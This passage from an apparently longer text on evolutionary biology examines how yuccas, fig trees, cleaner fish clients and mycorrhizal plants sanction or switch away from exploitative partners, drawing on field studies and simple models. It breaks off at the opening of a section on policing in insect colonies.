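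### Why these partnerships are risky

A female yucca moth collects pollen with specialized mouthparts and packs it under her head. Pellmyr (2003), in *Yuccas, Yucca Moths, and Coevolution*, describes loads of nearly 10,000 grains, which make up almost a tenth of the moth's weight. She lays eggs in the ovary of a newly opened flower and pushes some of the pollen into the stigma, the part that receives it. The larvae hatch within days and eat developing seeds.

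The yucca moth benefits from pollinating because an unpollinated flower produces no seeds for her larvae. But each extra larva that survives benefits her and eats more of the plant's seeds. She may also benefit from skipping some pollination. One species almost always pollinates after laying its first egg in a flower, but is more likely to skip pollination after later eggs.

A yucca has no good substitute for its moths. In the nineteenth century, the entomologist Charles Riley enclosed a yucca's flowers in a gauze bag with 25 honeybees for 72 hours, and no fruit developed, but flowers enclosed with yucca moths did produce fruit. Although a yucca depends on its moths, it opens far more flowers than it can turn into fruit, and it can keep some and drop others.

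Figs face a similar problem. A fig is hollow and lined with hundreds of tiny flowers. One or more female wasps, called foundresses, enter it, pollinate the flowers, lay their eggs and die there. In about half of fig species, the same fig produces both seeds and wasps. *A Role for Parasites in Stabilising the Fig-Pollinator Mutualism* explains that each flower can produce one seed or one wasp, so the tree loses a seed for every egg laid. The tree still needs some of the wasps, because the young females carry its pollen to other trees. A yucca gets no such direct return, since moth larvae leave the fruit, burrow into the soil and collect pollen only as adults, at least a year later.

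### Which flowers a yucca drops

In the best-known evidence for yuccas, published in 1994, Pellmyr and Chad Huth found that plants were less likely to keep flowers with many moth eggs and more likely to keep flowers with more pollen. When a flower drops, all the eggs and larvae inside it die, so a moth that lays too many eggs in a flower or brings too little pollen puts her offspring at greater risk.

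Shapiro and Addicott (2004), in *Re-evaluating the role of selective abscission in moth/yucca mutualisms*, concluded that *Yucca kanabensis* appears to respond to the damage moths do to its ovules, the structures that become seeds, while laying eggs. This damage is an imprecise measure of how much the larvae will eat. The number of damaged ovules varied considerably among flowers with the same number of egg-laying attempts, and it poorly predicted how many larvae would hatch and feed.

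Competition between two kinds of yucca moth also fits the idea that the plant responds to damage. One kind lays its eggs deep, through the ovary wall, and the other lays them near the surface. Addicott and Csotonyi (2001), in *Competition between mutualists*, found that flowers with deeply laid eggs were more likely to drop when the plant's other flowers held only shallow eggs. Whether a flower drops therefore depends partly on the plant's other flowers, much as a pea plant's treatment of a mediocre nodule depends on its other nodules.

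Pollen quality matters in a similar way. Moths often walk between flowers on the same plant and so deliver some of the plant's own pollen. Yuccas can produce fruit from this pollen, but Pellmyr reports that these fruits are much more likely to drop when they compete with fruits from another plant's pollen. A moth that carries pollen between plants therefore gives her larvae a better chance of surviving.

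Pellmyr proposes that this selective dropping helped the mutualism evolve. Plants in the yucca's family commonly produce many more flowers than they can turn into fruit. When the moths' ancestors began laying eggs in yucca flowers, most of those eggs died when the plants dropped the flowers. Females that delivered more pollen lost fewer offspring, so selection favoured better pollination. Yuccas could then stop putting resources into nectar for other, less effective visitors.

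A related moth, *Greya mitellae*, pollinates its host while drinking nectar, but its larvae live in the flowering stalk and leaf stems, so they do no better when the plant sets more seed. Pellmyr therefore expects no selection for the moth to pollinate better, even though it provides nearly all of the plant's pollination.

### Most flowers drop anyway

These findings do not show how much of the moths' mortality comes from selective dropping, because a plant with resources for only a few fruits must drop most of its flowers even if every moth pollinates well and lays few eggs.

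In *Yucca kanabensis*, the loss of flowers killed 95.5% of moth eggs. Shapiro and Addicott calculated that limited resources alone accounted for 93.9 percentage points of this, because 93.9% of visited flowers dropped. Selectivity added only 1.6 points.

Selectivity had a larger effect, however, when measured by the share of eggs that survived. If the plants had dropped the same number of flowers at random, 6.1% of the eggs would have survived. Only 4.5% did, which means the flowers that became fruits held about a quarter fewer eggs than the average visited flower.

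A small difference in how often a plant drops flowers can therefore make a large difference to a moth. Suppose, for illustration, a plant has 1,000 visited flowers, half with few eggs and half with many, and keeps only 60. If it keeps 40 with few eggs and 20 with many, it drops 92% of the first group and 96% of the second, but an egg in the first group is twice as likely to survive.

Whether this discourages a moth from laying many eggs in one flower depends on what limits her. If she has a fixed number of eggs, she does better to lay them where each has a higher chance of survival. But yucca moths live for only a few days, so a moth might run out of time before she runs out of eggs. In the example, doubling the eggs in a flower halves its chance of becoming a fruit, so the expected number of survivors from that flower stays the same. If tripling the eggs also only halved that chance, she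 would gain by laying the extra eggs.

Selective dropping can also favour some moths over others without limiting the number of moths. Shapiro and Addicott found that egg mortality did not rise on flower stalks where moths had laid more eggs per flower. They concluded that dropping may limit the density of moths but cannot be a general explanation of how moth populations are regulated. We would expect egg mortality not to rise if a plant keeps whichever flowers are best relative to the rest, because it still keeps some flowers even when all of them have many eggs.

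### Unpredictable dropping

Some yuccas drop flowers in patterns that moths could hardly use. James, Hoffman and colleagues (1994), in *Fruit abortion in Yucca elata and its implications for the mutualistic association*, followed 38 flower stalks through one season in New Mexico. The stalks produced 11,786 flowers but only 699 mature fruits. The researchers pollinated every flower by hand on four other stalks, and 7.9% became fruits, which was not significantly different from the rate under natural pollination. The plants seemed to lack the resources for more fruit, although an experiment on four stalks could have detected only a large difference.

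They also watched moths lay eggs in and pollinate 31 flowers, 28 of which later dropped. Moths had laid eggs only once or twice in the three that became fruits, but the sample was too small to test whether repeated egg-laying makes a flower more likely to drop. Each stalk's fruits usually came from flowers that opened within a span of about five nights, which could fall at the beginning, middle or end of flowering. Neither the weather nor the number of moths explained how much fruit the plants produced.

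James and colleagues suggested that even unpredictable dropping of flowers could stop moths from laying too many eggs in one flower. Suppose each flower has a 10% chance of becoming a fruit. A moth that lays ten eggs in one flower has a 90% chance of losing them all. If she lays one egg in each of ten flowers whose fates are independent, that chance falls to about 35%. She would probably need to visit several plants, because flowers that open together on one stalk tend to succeed or fail together.

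But the average number of surviving eggs is the same in both cases, so in a large population this benefit alone would probably favour spreading eggs only weakly. If larvae in the same fruit compete for seeds, spreading eggs also helps by reducing crowding. Neither benefit rewards a moth for bringing more or better pollen, so unpredictable dropping cannot have all the effects that Pellmyr attributes to selective dropping.

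Other yuccas drop flowers more predictably, but partly for reasons unrelated to the moths' behaviour. Huth and Pellmyr (1997), in *Non-random fruit retention in Yucca filamentosa*, reported that the plants were more likely to keep flowers that opened late or grew farther out on the stalk. Beetles accounted for 37% of the flowers lost. *Presence of fruits decreases probability of retaining flowers* reports that *Yucca glauca* plants that already have fruits are less likely to keep later flowers.

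Moths may adjust their egg-laying to the risk that a flower will be dropped. The flowers of *Yucca glauca* open from the bottom of the stalk upwards, so the fruits below a flower indicate how many the plant has already kept. *Phytophagous insect oviposition shifts in response to probability of flower abortion* predicted that moths would lay fewer eggs in flowers above many fruits, and reported that egg-laying did shift with the risk of a flower being dropped. A moth that avoids risky flowers can lose fewer eggs without becoming a better pollinator.

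The yucca studies provide evidence that some yuccas selectively drop flowers with many damaged ovules or poor pollen, which could favour more careful moths. But Shapiro and Addicott note that several pairs of yucca and moth show no selective dropping, so something else must limit the damage in those cases.

### Fig wasps without pollen

Experiments on figs can test the response more directly, because a wasp usually has all its offspring in one fig. *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism* (Jandér and Herre, 2010) studied six fig species near the Panama Canal. Four have wasps that pollinate actively, gathering pollen with their front legs, storing it in pockets on their bodies and spending 2–5% of their time inside the new fig depositing it. The other two are pollinated passively. Their figs produce so much pollen that it covers the wasps as they leave, and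 the wasps do no extra work to deliver it.

The experimenters produced wasps without pollen by opening nearly ripe figs and removing the male flowers before the female wasps emerged. They then put one wasp, with or without pollen, into each receptive fig and covered the twigs with mesh to keep other insects out. The treatment did not seem to reduce the number of eggs a wasp could lay, so any difference in offspring had to arise afterwards.

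They measured two parts of the sanction. The tree could drop the whole fig, which killed every larva inside, or it could keep the fig while fewer wasps survived. For each species, they multiplied the relative proportion of figs that matured by the relative number of offspring in those figs:

relative fitness = relative proportion of figs kept × relative number of offspring per kept fig

In *Ficus citrifolia*, unpollinated figs were 2.8% as likely to mature as pollinated ones, and those that matured produced 4.9% as many wasps. Multiplying these figures gives a wasp without pollen about 0.14% of normal fitness. In *Ficus popenoei*, the corresponding figures were 78% and 88%, and a wasp without pollen kept about 67% of normal fitness.

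The experimenters also caught wild wasps and checked them for pollen. They counted the foundresses in naturally visited figs of the four active species, because a wasp that enters alone cannot rely on another wasp's pollen.

| Fig species | Pollination | Fitness lost by a lone wasp without pollen | Wild wasps without pollen | Wasps that were the only foundress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F. citrifolia* | Active | 99.9% | 0.3% | 52% |
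| *F. nymphaeifolia* | Active | 84% | 0.3% | 24% |
| *F. obtusifolia* | Active | 56% | 1.0% | 71% |
| *F. popenoei* | Active | 33% | 5.0% | 7% |
| *F. maxima* | Passive | No significant loss | 0% | Not counted |
| *F. insipida* | Passive | No significant loss | 0% | Not counted |

All 2,151 wild wasps from passively pollinated figs carried pollen. These wasps put no effort into pollination that they could save by cheating, and they can hardly avoid carrying pollen, so their hosts have little need for sanctions. Among actively pollinated figs, wasps without pollen were more common in species with weaker sanctions. The correlation was −0.996 on a logarithmic scale and remained very strong after the researchers allowed for the wasps' shared ancestry.

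However, the correlation rests on only four species, and *F. popenoei* had about ten times as many pollen-free wasps as the others. Weak sanctions may have let these wasps spread, but some other difference between the species could also explain the pattern. Jandér and Herre did not know whether the wasps inherited their lack of pollen or gained anything from it. Wasps that gained nothing would be defective partners rather than cheaters.

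### Why sanctioned wasps die

Wasps without pollen might have fewer offspring simply because their larvae cannot develop in unpollinated flowers. Jandér and Herre (2016) examined the four active species for signs of four possible causes. Pollination might help the wasps start galls, the swollen flowers in which their larvae grow. The larvae might need the food tissue that forms in a fertilized seed. The tree might produce a toxin that kills wasps in unpollinated figs, or it might send those figs fewer resources.

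On six of the nine trees in the comparison, including those of the passive species, unpollinated figs contained about as many galls as pollinated ones. On the other three, they contained slightly fewer. But in the active species, many more larvae died partway through development in unpollinated figs than in pollinated ones. This makes it unlikely that the wasps failed to lay eggs or start galls.

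The unpollinated figs also grew less. On one *F. nymphaeifolia* tree, the fig wall weighed about 0.72 grams without pollination and 1.02 grams with it, excluding seeds and wasps. The surviving wasps were lighter too. A shortage of resources explains all these changes, while a toxin aimed at wasps would not obviously make the fig wall lighter. The researchers preferred the resource explanation but could not exclude a toxin.

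Researchers suggested in 2010 that fig sanctions grew out of a common plant response, dropping unpollinated flowers. In their experiment, trees dropped every fig that received neither a wasp nor pollen. Trees often keep unpollinated figs that contain wasp eggs, perhaps because the young female wasps may still carry pollen to other trees. Sending more resources to figs with both seeds and wasps benefits the tree directly, as sending carbon to better nodules benefits a legume. It also lowers the fitness of wasps that bring no pollen.

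Fig sanctions vary widely in how much they rely on dropping figs and how much on the death of larvae. In an experiment reported in *Host sanctions in fig–fig wasp mutualism*, Guan, Peng and Yang (2007) found that almost all figs that wasps had entered completed their development, but wasps with pollen produced significantly larger broods. Wang, Dunn and Sun (2014), in *Discriminative host sanctions in a fig-wasp mutualism*, found that dropping in *Ficus racemosa* depended on both the number of foundresses and the presence of pollen. In the unpollinated figs that the trees kept, more of the female larvae died. Because only females can found new broods, this sanction is harsher than it appears when all offspring are counted together.

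The sex of the brood also affects its survival. In *Selective resource allocation may promote a sex ratio in pollinator fig wasps*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2016) found that virgin foundresses, which can lay only male eggs, had fewer offspring than mated ones in *F. racemosa*. Males do not carry pollen to other trees, so a fig full of males is worth less to the tree.

### Two wasps in one fig

A wasp that carries no pollen can avoid much of the penalty by sharing a fig with one that does. Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012), in *Precision of host sanctions in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, tested this on two *F. nymphaeifolia* trees. They put two wasps into each fig, with both, neither or only one carrying pollen. In the 28 figs with one wasp of each kind, they used genetic markers to match offspring to mothers.

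When a pollen-free wasp shared a fig with a pollinator, it had about as many offspring as the pollinator, and they were no smaller on average. It should have had fewer if the tree penalized individual flowers according to which wasp used them. Pollen-free wasps also produced significantly more offspring when they shared a fig with a pollinator than when they shared it with another pollen-free wasp. So the sanction acts on the whole fig. The pollinator may have spread some of its pollen to flowers that held the pollen-free wasp's eggs, but the pollen-free wasp escapes the penalty whether or not that happened.

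On one of the trees, a pollinator that shared a fig with a wasp that failed to pollinate produced significantly fewer offspring than one that shared a fig with another pollinator. The sample on that tree was small, but good strains in mixed pea nodules also suffer from their companions' failure.

The formula from the first section, *s*(1 − *m*), multiplies the severity of a sanction by the fraction of cheaters it reaches. Suppose every wasp that shares a fig escapes the sanction. In *F. citrifolia*, where 52% of wasps enter alone, the average penalty would be 0.999 × 0.52, or about 52%. In *F. popenoei*, where 7% enter alone, it would be 0.33 × 0.07, or about 2%.

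A penalty of 2% might not outweigh the benefit of cheating. A wasp that skips pollination saves 2–5% of its time in the fig, and if it could turn all of that time into extra offspring, it would gain about as much as it lost, or more. This estimate is rough because some companions would also lack pollen, nobody has measured how the saved time affects reproduction, and the test of precision used a different fig species. But it may help explain why wasps without pollen are more common in *F. popenoei* than we would expect from the sanction on a lone wasp.

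Sanctions against pollinators that bring no pollen also don't explain what stops one that does from filling every flower with eggs. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* reports that heat and crowding partly prevent this in *F. racemosa*. Wasps die sooner in summer and leave many flowers unused. In winter they live longer, and a few wasps can turn most of a fig's flowers into galls. When many wasps enter the same fig, they interfere with one another and use a smaller share of the flowers. The figs keep their entrances open long enough for several wasps to enter, so crowding can protect seeds, though it also helps wasps without pollen escape sanctions.

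### Wasps that never pollinate, and other plants

Figs also lose resources to parasitic wasps that never enter them. These wasps lay eggs through the fig's wall, and their larvae feed on the fig or on the pollinators inside. *Fig abscission as a defense mechanism of Ficus trees against parasitism*, published in 2025, examines whether trees defend themselves by dropping infested figs. The tree would lose the seeds and young pollinators in any fig it dropped, so dropping it would benefit the tree only if the parasites had left too little of value to be worth the resources needed to ripen it. Sanctions on pollinators can select for better pollination, but these parasitic wasps don't pollinate, so dropping figs could only reduce their numbers or favour wasps that attack figs less heavily.

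According to the same study, fig trees do not all respond alike. In *Ficus microcarpa*, figs were no more likely to drop when a cheating relative of the pollinator was present. To show that dropping figs is a defence against parasites, researchers would need to find that heavily attacked figs drop more often than similar figs with few parasites, and that the parasites die as a result.

*Leafflower–leafflower moth mutualism in the Neotropics* describes a similar partnership in a third group of plants, the leafflowers. Moths actively pollinate some of the roughly 1,200 leafflower species and lay eggs in their flowers. A 2010 experiment by Goto and colleagues found that leafflowers of the genus *Glochidion* selectively drop the flowers that moths have overexploited. Jandér and colleagues cite it alongside the yucca work as evidence of sanctions. Leafflowers and their moths belong to different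 families from yuccas and yucca moths, so this response has probably evolved more than once.

Selective dropping is not universal among plants whose pollinators eat seeds. In *Oviposition by mutualistic seed-consuming pollinators reduces fruit abortion*, Song, Stöcklin and colleagues (2016) found that flowers of *Rheum nobile*, a Himalayan relative of rhubarb, were less likely to drop if they had eggs from the pollinating fly. The researchers measured a plant hormone to test whether the flies manipulate the plant, and examined whether the flies choose flowers that would have survived anyway. Either explanation would weaken the plant's control over the insect.

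*Plant chemical defence* reports that as more fly larvae develop in a globeflower fruit, each one is exposed to more of a defensive compound. The same paper describes models of yuccas and senita cacti in which dropping fruit keeps the harm from eaten seeds below the benefit of pollination. In these models, as in the globeflower, the insects' losses have to increase with their number. Shapiro and Addicott did not find this relationship when they compared *Yucca kanabensis* stalks with more and fewer eggs per flower.

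### Dropping a fruit and starving a nodule

Dropping a fruit harms the insects inside more than starving a nodule harms its bacteria. Sanctioned rhizobia in soybeans still leave about half the usual number of descendants, but no larvae survive in a dropped yucca flower or fig. Yuccas also act faster, dropping flowers within days of pollination, while sanctioned pea nodules take weeks to lose many of their living bacteria.

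How much a partner loses depends on how widely it has spread its offspring. A fig wasp dies in the fig it enters, so losing that fig can end its reproduction. A yucca moth can lay eggs in many flowers, so when the plant drops one, every egg in that flower dies but the moth loses only part of her brood. A rhizobial strain can similarly occupy many nodules on many plants.

A plant that drops a whole fruit cannot adjust the penalty to the behaviour of each insect inside. Several moths may lay eggs in the same yucca flower, and if the plant drops it because one moth laid too many, the others' offspring die as well. Fig trees can still vary their response to each fig as a whole, as soybeans and peas do with nodules, since a fig with more pollen receives more resources and more wasps survive in it.

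But a graded response is imprecise if it treats all partners in a fruit or nodule alike. When only one of two wasps brings pollen, the fig gets an intermediate amount, and the tree does not single out the wasp that brought none. Some legumes may be more precise, penalizing individual cells within a nodule, but the *F. nymphaeifolia* experiment found no sign of a comparable response to individual flowers within a fig.

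## How does the option of switching partners keep cooperation going?

Some organisms can leave a bad partner for another. Reef fish that visit cleaner fish to have parasites removed can go to a different cleaner after a bad experience, and experiments show that losing a client makes cleaners eat less-preferred food. But a client's access to other cleaners explains only part of how well cleaners treat it. Among plants and the fungi that trade with their roots, some experiments found that each side gives more to partners that give more, while others did not.

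### Biological market theory

Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein set out biological market theory in 1994. It treats cooperating organisms as two classes of traders, such as cleaners and clients, that exchange goods or services. Members of each class compete for partners in the other, and each trader prefers the partner that offers the best rate. In *Marine cleaning mutualisms provide new insights in biological market dynamics*, written with Bshary, Noë argues that a market allows a range of rates and that the traders' outside options set the limits of that range.

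Earlier models of cooperation, such as the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, usually gave players no alternative partners. In *Biological trade and markets*, Hammerstein and Noë (2016) take the scarcity of convincing natural examples as a sign that such models have limited significance. They still regard partner choice as an extension of the older theory, because leaving a partner affects that partner much as defecting does in the game.

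A small example with invented numbers shows how rivals change the terms. Suppose a plant has 100 units of carbon for its fungi and divides it in proportion to the phosphorus each one supplies. Each unit of phosphorus costs a fungus one unit of carbon. If a fungus supplies *x* and its rivals together supply *X*, it is left with

100*x*/(*x* + *X*) − *x*.

If *n* identical fungi (*n* ≥ 2) each supply 100(*n* − 1)/*n*² units, none can gain by changing its own supply.

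| Number of fungi | Phosphorus from each | Total phosphorus for the plant | Carbon each fungus keeps after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

A lone fungus gets all the carbon however little phosphorus it supplies. Once it has a rival, it loses carbon by supplying less, and the plant gets 50 units of phosphorus for the same amount of carbon. Each further rival increases the phosphorus the plant gets for its carbon by a smaller amount. In this example, the fungi have no other plant to supply. If they did, plants would also have to compete for fungi, and the fungi would get more carbon for their phosphorus.

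Wild vervet monkeys responded in much this way when a rival food provider appeared. In an experiment that Hammerstein and Noë describe, researchers let one low-ranking female provide food for her group, and other monkeys groomed her in return. When the researchers let a second female do the same, the first received significantly less grooming.

Alternatives can also reduce how much a helper has to give. In some paper wasps, subordinate females forage for a group led by a dominant female. *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps* first tested whether such females could go elsewhere. Researchers removed 32 nests that a new female had just joined, along with all the original residents, and released only the joiner. At least 24 of the 32 joiners then entered other established nests or started new ones with other females, as did 17 of 34 established subordinates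 released in the same way. When the researchers gave subordinates more outside options, they foraged less for their groups, as the theory predicts if dominants have to compete for helpers.

Over many generations, partner choice can change how partners look. Older male lazuli buntings, a North American songbird, let only the dullest-looking yearling males settle beside them. The yearling attracts a female, who mates with both males, and the yearling helps raise the older male's young along with his own. Because dull yearlings get these places, selection favours growing adult plumage later.

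### Cleaner fish and their clients

The cleaner wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus* lives in a small territory on a coral reef, called a cleaning station. Other fish, its clients, come to the station, where it eats the parasites on their skin. A cleaner has 800 to 3,000 of these interactions a day. Cleaners prefer the mucus that protects a client's skin to the parasites, and clients jolt when a cleaner takes a bite. Most clients do not eat cleaners, so they cannot cheat a cleaner in return.

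A client's response to a bite depends on whether it can go to another cleaning station. Residents have small home ranges with only one station, while visitors can reach two or more. Field studies from 2002 found that residents mainly chase a cleaner that bites them, and that visitors swim off and use a different station for their next inspection. *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism* (Bshary and Grutter, 2005) took these findings as its starting point.

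Visitors also leave if a cleaner makes them wait while it serves another client, so cleaners have a reason to serve them first. To test whether cleaners can learn this, researchers offered fish two plates with one piece of food each. They took one plate away unless the fish ate from it first, and left the other until the fish had eaten from it. A fish therefore got both pieces only if it started with the removable plate. All six adult cleaners in one comparative study learned to do this, while most of the chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchin monkeys failed within 100 trials. In later experiments, cleaners from reefs with many cleaners and visitors did better than those from sparsely populated reefs, which suggests that they bring the rule with them from the reef.

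One weakness of comparing residents with visitors is that they are usually different species, and visitors tend to be larger. *Competition encourages cooperation* avoided this problem by studying one client species whose members differed in their ability to switch cleaners. These clients received better service when cleaners had to compete for them.

### Plates that leave and plates that chase

Bshary and Grutter tested directly whether cleaners change what they eat when clients leave or chase them. They caught 24 cleaners on the Great Barrier Reef and fed them from plastic plates that stood in for clients. The plates held prawn, which the fish preferred, and a mixture containing fish flakes. In the first test, 91% of the items the cleaners ate first were prawn.

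The researchers then divided the fish into three groups of eight and gave each fish six training trials.

| Group | What happened after a cleaner ate prawn | Change in preference for prawn |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | Rose from 92% to 100% |
| Leaving | The plate left for 60 seconds; after a second prawn, it left until the next trial | Fell significantly |
| Chasing | The plate chased the fish for 1–2 seconds; after a second prawn, it chased the fish and then left until the next trial | Fell significantly |

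Eating flakes had no bad consequences in any group. In the final test, the plates did not react, so every fish could safely have eaten all the prawn first. Cleaners from the leaving and chasing groups still ate less prawn than before training. They had learned quickly, perhaps because cleaners on a reef get feedback from clients all day.

The experiment did not fully separate the two responses. Fish in the chasing group also lost the plate after their second prawn, so they may have learned as much from losing the food as from being chased. In the leaving group, the plate always came back, and no rival cleaner fed from it in the meantime. The experiment therefore shows that ending an interaction can change a cleaner's behaviour, but it did not test what happens when a client switches to a competitor.

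A client's threat to leave can keep a cleaner cooperating even if the two never meet again. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* (Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues, 2026) models a single visit. At time *t*, the client gains *k* − *t* from continued cleaning, where *k* is its initial need, and this gain falls to zero as the cleaner removes the parasites. The client leaves when the harm from bites exceeds the gain. With *k* at 0.75, it tolerates bites at a rate of up to 0.5 when *t* is 0.25, but only up to 0.25 when *t* is 0.5. The cleaner does not know the client's need, and the model predicts that it will bite less as the visit goes on, even though fewer parasites remain.

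The researchers filmed *L. dimidiatus* and a related cleaner, *L. bicolor*. *L. bicolor* roves over a large area, so its clients cannot easily choose whether to meet it again. In 88 interactions with at least two jolts, the researchers compared the time before the first jolt with the time between the first and second. They also tested 12 fish of each species in the laboratory, counting how many flakes a fish ate before each prawn. Both sets of results supported the prediction. People in repeated games with a known end tend to do the opposite, cooperating less as the end approaches.

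### When alternatives do not set the terms

Being chased and the risk of being eaten also seem to make cleaners treat clients well. Residents have fewer alternatives than visitors, so cleaners would bite them more often if alternatives alone determined service. Hammerstein and Noë cite fieldwork in which residents did get worse service, but Bshary and Noë report that residents do not jolt more often once researchers account for body size. Bshary and Noë attribute this to residents chasing cleaners. When a cleaner next meets a client that chased it, it avoids biting the client and strokes it with its fins, which lowers the client's level of the stress hormone cortisol. Predatory clients get excellent service whether or not they can go elsewhere, apparently because they could eat the cleaner.

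Another cleaning station nearby is little use to a client fish that cannot get away from the first one. Slow, clumsy swimmers jolt most often. One species of pufferfish jolted in every interaction with adult cleaners that researchers observed, and at almost every touch, so the cleaners may be parasites to it. The same field study found that a client's alternatives, manoeuvrability, size, parasite load and mucus quality influenced jolting about equally.

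When Triki and colleagues removed almost half the cleaners from a reef, the remaining cleaners had more interactions with visitors, as expected, but the rates of jolting and stroking did not change. This does not fit a simple theory of supply and demand, in which cleaners with fewer rivals should have been able to bite more and stroke less.

Appetite may explain this, because a cleaner with plenty of clients eats well, gains little from another bite of mucus and has less reason to risk ending the visit. The 2025 paper *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* supports part of this explanation, since well-fed cleaners cooperated more unless the temptation was high. The clients may still have been worse off after the removal, because fewer cleaners meant fewer inspections and probably more parasites. A shortage of partners can therefore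 make exchanges less frequent without changing their terms.

Bshary and Noë disagree about whether a mucus bite is always cheating. Bshary says it is, because it benefits the cleaner and harms the client. Noë thinks a bite can be part of what the client gives in exchange for cleaning, with the cleaner trying to take as much as the client will accept. Bshary doubts that clients negotiate in this way. A client that leaves after a bite may just be avoiding a place where it was bitten. Both accounts predict that it will leave, so we can't tell from departures alone who is right. It would help to know whether the same client tolerates fewer bites after researchers add another cleaning station nearby.

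### Males that chase their partners

Cleaners often inspect large clients in pairs, usually a male and a smaller female. If the female bites the client and it leaves, the male loses his meal too. The client's departure, like a fig tree's sanction on two wasps in one fig, affects both partners when only one is at fault.

*Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish* (Raihani, Grutter and Bshary, 2010) tested how males respond, using eight pairs and the same kind of plates. The experimenters removed the plate as soon as a fish ate prawn and returned it 60 seconds later. Males chased females more often when the female had caused the removal. After a chase, females were less likely to eat prawn when the plate came back, and the males got more food.

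The females might have learned just from losing the plate, so the researchers also ran trials in which a partition stopped the male from chasing them. Females that had eaten prawn the first time were then equally likely to do so again, and the males ate no more than before. The researchers call the chase third-party punishment because the female bites the client rather than the male. But the male is also protecting his own food supply, so he need not be acting for the client's sake.

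The experiment used only eight pairs and ran the second test after one minute, so it cannot show how long the effect lasts. It is also unclear what prompts males to punish. In *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see*, males punished cheating females whether or not they could see the females feed, which suggests that males may respond to some other cue in the female's behaviour. *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* found that unfamiliar males were more aggressive to females and that females cooperated more with them. A male and female that have lived together for a long time may depend on each other's success, in which case hurting her would also harm him.

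### Plants and fungi that can both choose

Mycorrhizal fungi live in plant roots and spread fine threads through the soil. They supply the plant with phosphorus and other minerals in exchange for carbon. One plant can host several fungi and one fungus can connect several plants, so either side can favour better partners without dropping the others entirely.

Hammerstein and Noë describe a model by Wyatt and colleagues in which plants and fungi can each obtain both carbon and phosphorus, but getting more of one means getting less of the other. Selection can maintain trade if each trader divides its goods among its partners in proportion to what each partner gives it. All traders then get the same exchange rate. But the trade lasts only if each trader has enough competitors of its own kind. The lone fungus in the earlier example had none, so it had no reason to supply phosphorus.

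The model may also explain why mycorrhizal fungi today do not get carbon directly. Competition for plants would have favoured fungi that specialized in phosphorus, and those fungi could then have lost the ability to get carbon for themselves. Trade between species can therefore remove an outside option over time, leaving a specialized fungus able to switch plants but unable to live without one.

In 2011, Kiers and colleagues tested whether plants and their root fungi both reward better partners. They grew *Medicago truncatula*, the relative of alfalfa used in the nodule studies, with fungi that differed in how much they helped the plant. They gave the plants carbon dioxide containing a heavy form of carbon, traced that carbon into the fungi's RNA, and found that more of it reached the more cooperative fungus. In root cultures on divided plates, roots gave more carbon to fungi with more phosphorus,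 and fungi passed more phosphorus to roots with more sugar.

In other experiments, plants did not receive nutrients in proportion to the carbon they supplied. In 2012, Walder and colleagues grew flax and sorghum with a shared fungal network. The sorghum supplied much more of the carbon, but the flax received most of the phosphorus and nitrogen. In 2020, Charters, Sait and Field traced carbon and phosphorus between wheat and a single fungus. Wheat with aphids gave the fungus much less carbon, but the fungus kept supplying phosphorus at about the same rate.

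The partners may discriminate despite these results. A plant that makes more carbon than it can use loses little by giving some away, so supplying more carbon may have harmed sorghum less than the amounts suggest. The fungus that traded with aphid-infested wheat may have had no better plant to supply, in which case, under market theory, it had little to gain by withholding phosphorus. Fungi can also store nutrients, so what a plant receives in one week need not match the carbon it supplied that week. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to give the fungus a choice of plants and measure what each side loses in each exchange. Even if the mismatch is real, plants and fungi could benefit from keeping each other healthy, as in the fitness-feedback model of mycorrhizas.

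Even a plant that discriminates well has to pay some poor fungi. Christian and Bever (2018), in *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms*, point out that, as with rhizobia, a plant must provide carbon before it can judge what a fungus supplies. Fungi that give nothing back do best on this start-up carbon because they avoid the cost of helping. Helpful fungi do best on the carbon the plant gives out later, provided it discriminates strongly enough. In the model, this requires

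*f* > *bs*/(*b* − *d*),

where *f* is the plant's preference for the helpful fungus (0 for none, 1 for complete), *s* is the proportion by which helping reduces the fungus's maximum birth rate, *b* is that maximum rate without the cost, and *d* is the death rate. If *s* is 0.2 and *d* is a fifth of *b*, for example, *f* must exceed 0.25. Because the two kinds of fungi have the advantage on different carbon, both can persist at intermediate levels of preference.

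### What switching requires

Switching needs an available alternative, some way to compare it with the present partner, and a cost of moving that is lower than the loss from staying. If staying is worth *v*, the alternative is worth *u* and moving costs *c*, an organism gains by leaving when

*u* − *c* > *v*.

Suppose a good cleaning is worth 10 to a client, and the next station offers service worth 9. If moving there loses the client 2, the cleaner can take bites until its own service is worth only 7 before the client does better by leaving. If moving loses the client 4, the cleaner can take bites until its service is worth only 5. The more the client loses by moving, the more the cleaner can exploit it, even though the next station's service is equally good in both cases.

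Comparing partners can be easy. A visiting client can return after a good inspection and go elsewhere after a bad one, and pea plants compare nodules they already have. Comparison takes more resources when an organism has to supply a new partner before it can judge it, as plants do with fungi. The carbon a plant gives a new fungus is then part of *c*, and the plant might do better to keep a mediocre fungus than to supply several unknown ones.

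Easy switching can also help cheaters. *Game theory in biology* describes models in which a cheater quickly exploits one partner after another, and in which better detection or a higher cost of switching can counteract this. However, a higher cost of switching makes it harder for victims to leave as well as for cheaters to find new ones. *L. bicolor*, the roving cleaner, can go after new clients instead of waiting for old ones to return. Its clients jolt more than those of *L. dimidiatus*, and it has more fish scales in its stomach, but it gives better service in the core of its range, where local clients can seek it out or avoid it.

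## How do insect colonies police their own members?

A honeybee worker cannot easily leave her colony for a better one, the way a reef fish can leave a cleaner fish that bites. Workers instead stop one another from cheating, mainly by eating the eggs that other workers lay. In colonies with a queen, only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. Comparisons between species suggest that fewer workers try to reproduce where policing is effective. But some lineages of honeybees have evolved ways to escape policing, and one of these lineages has destroyed thousands of colonies a year.

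### Enforcers that could cheat

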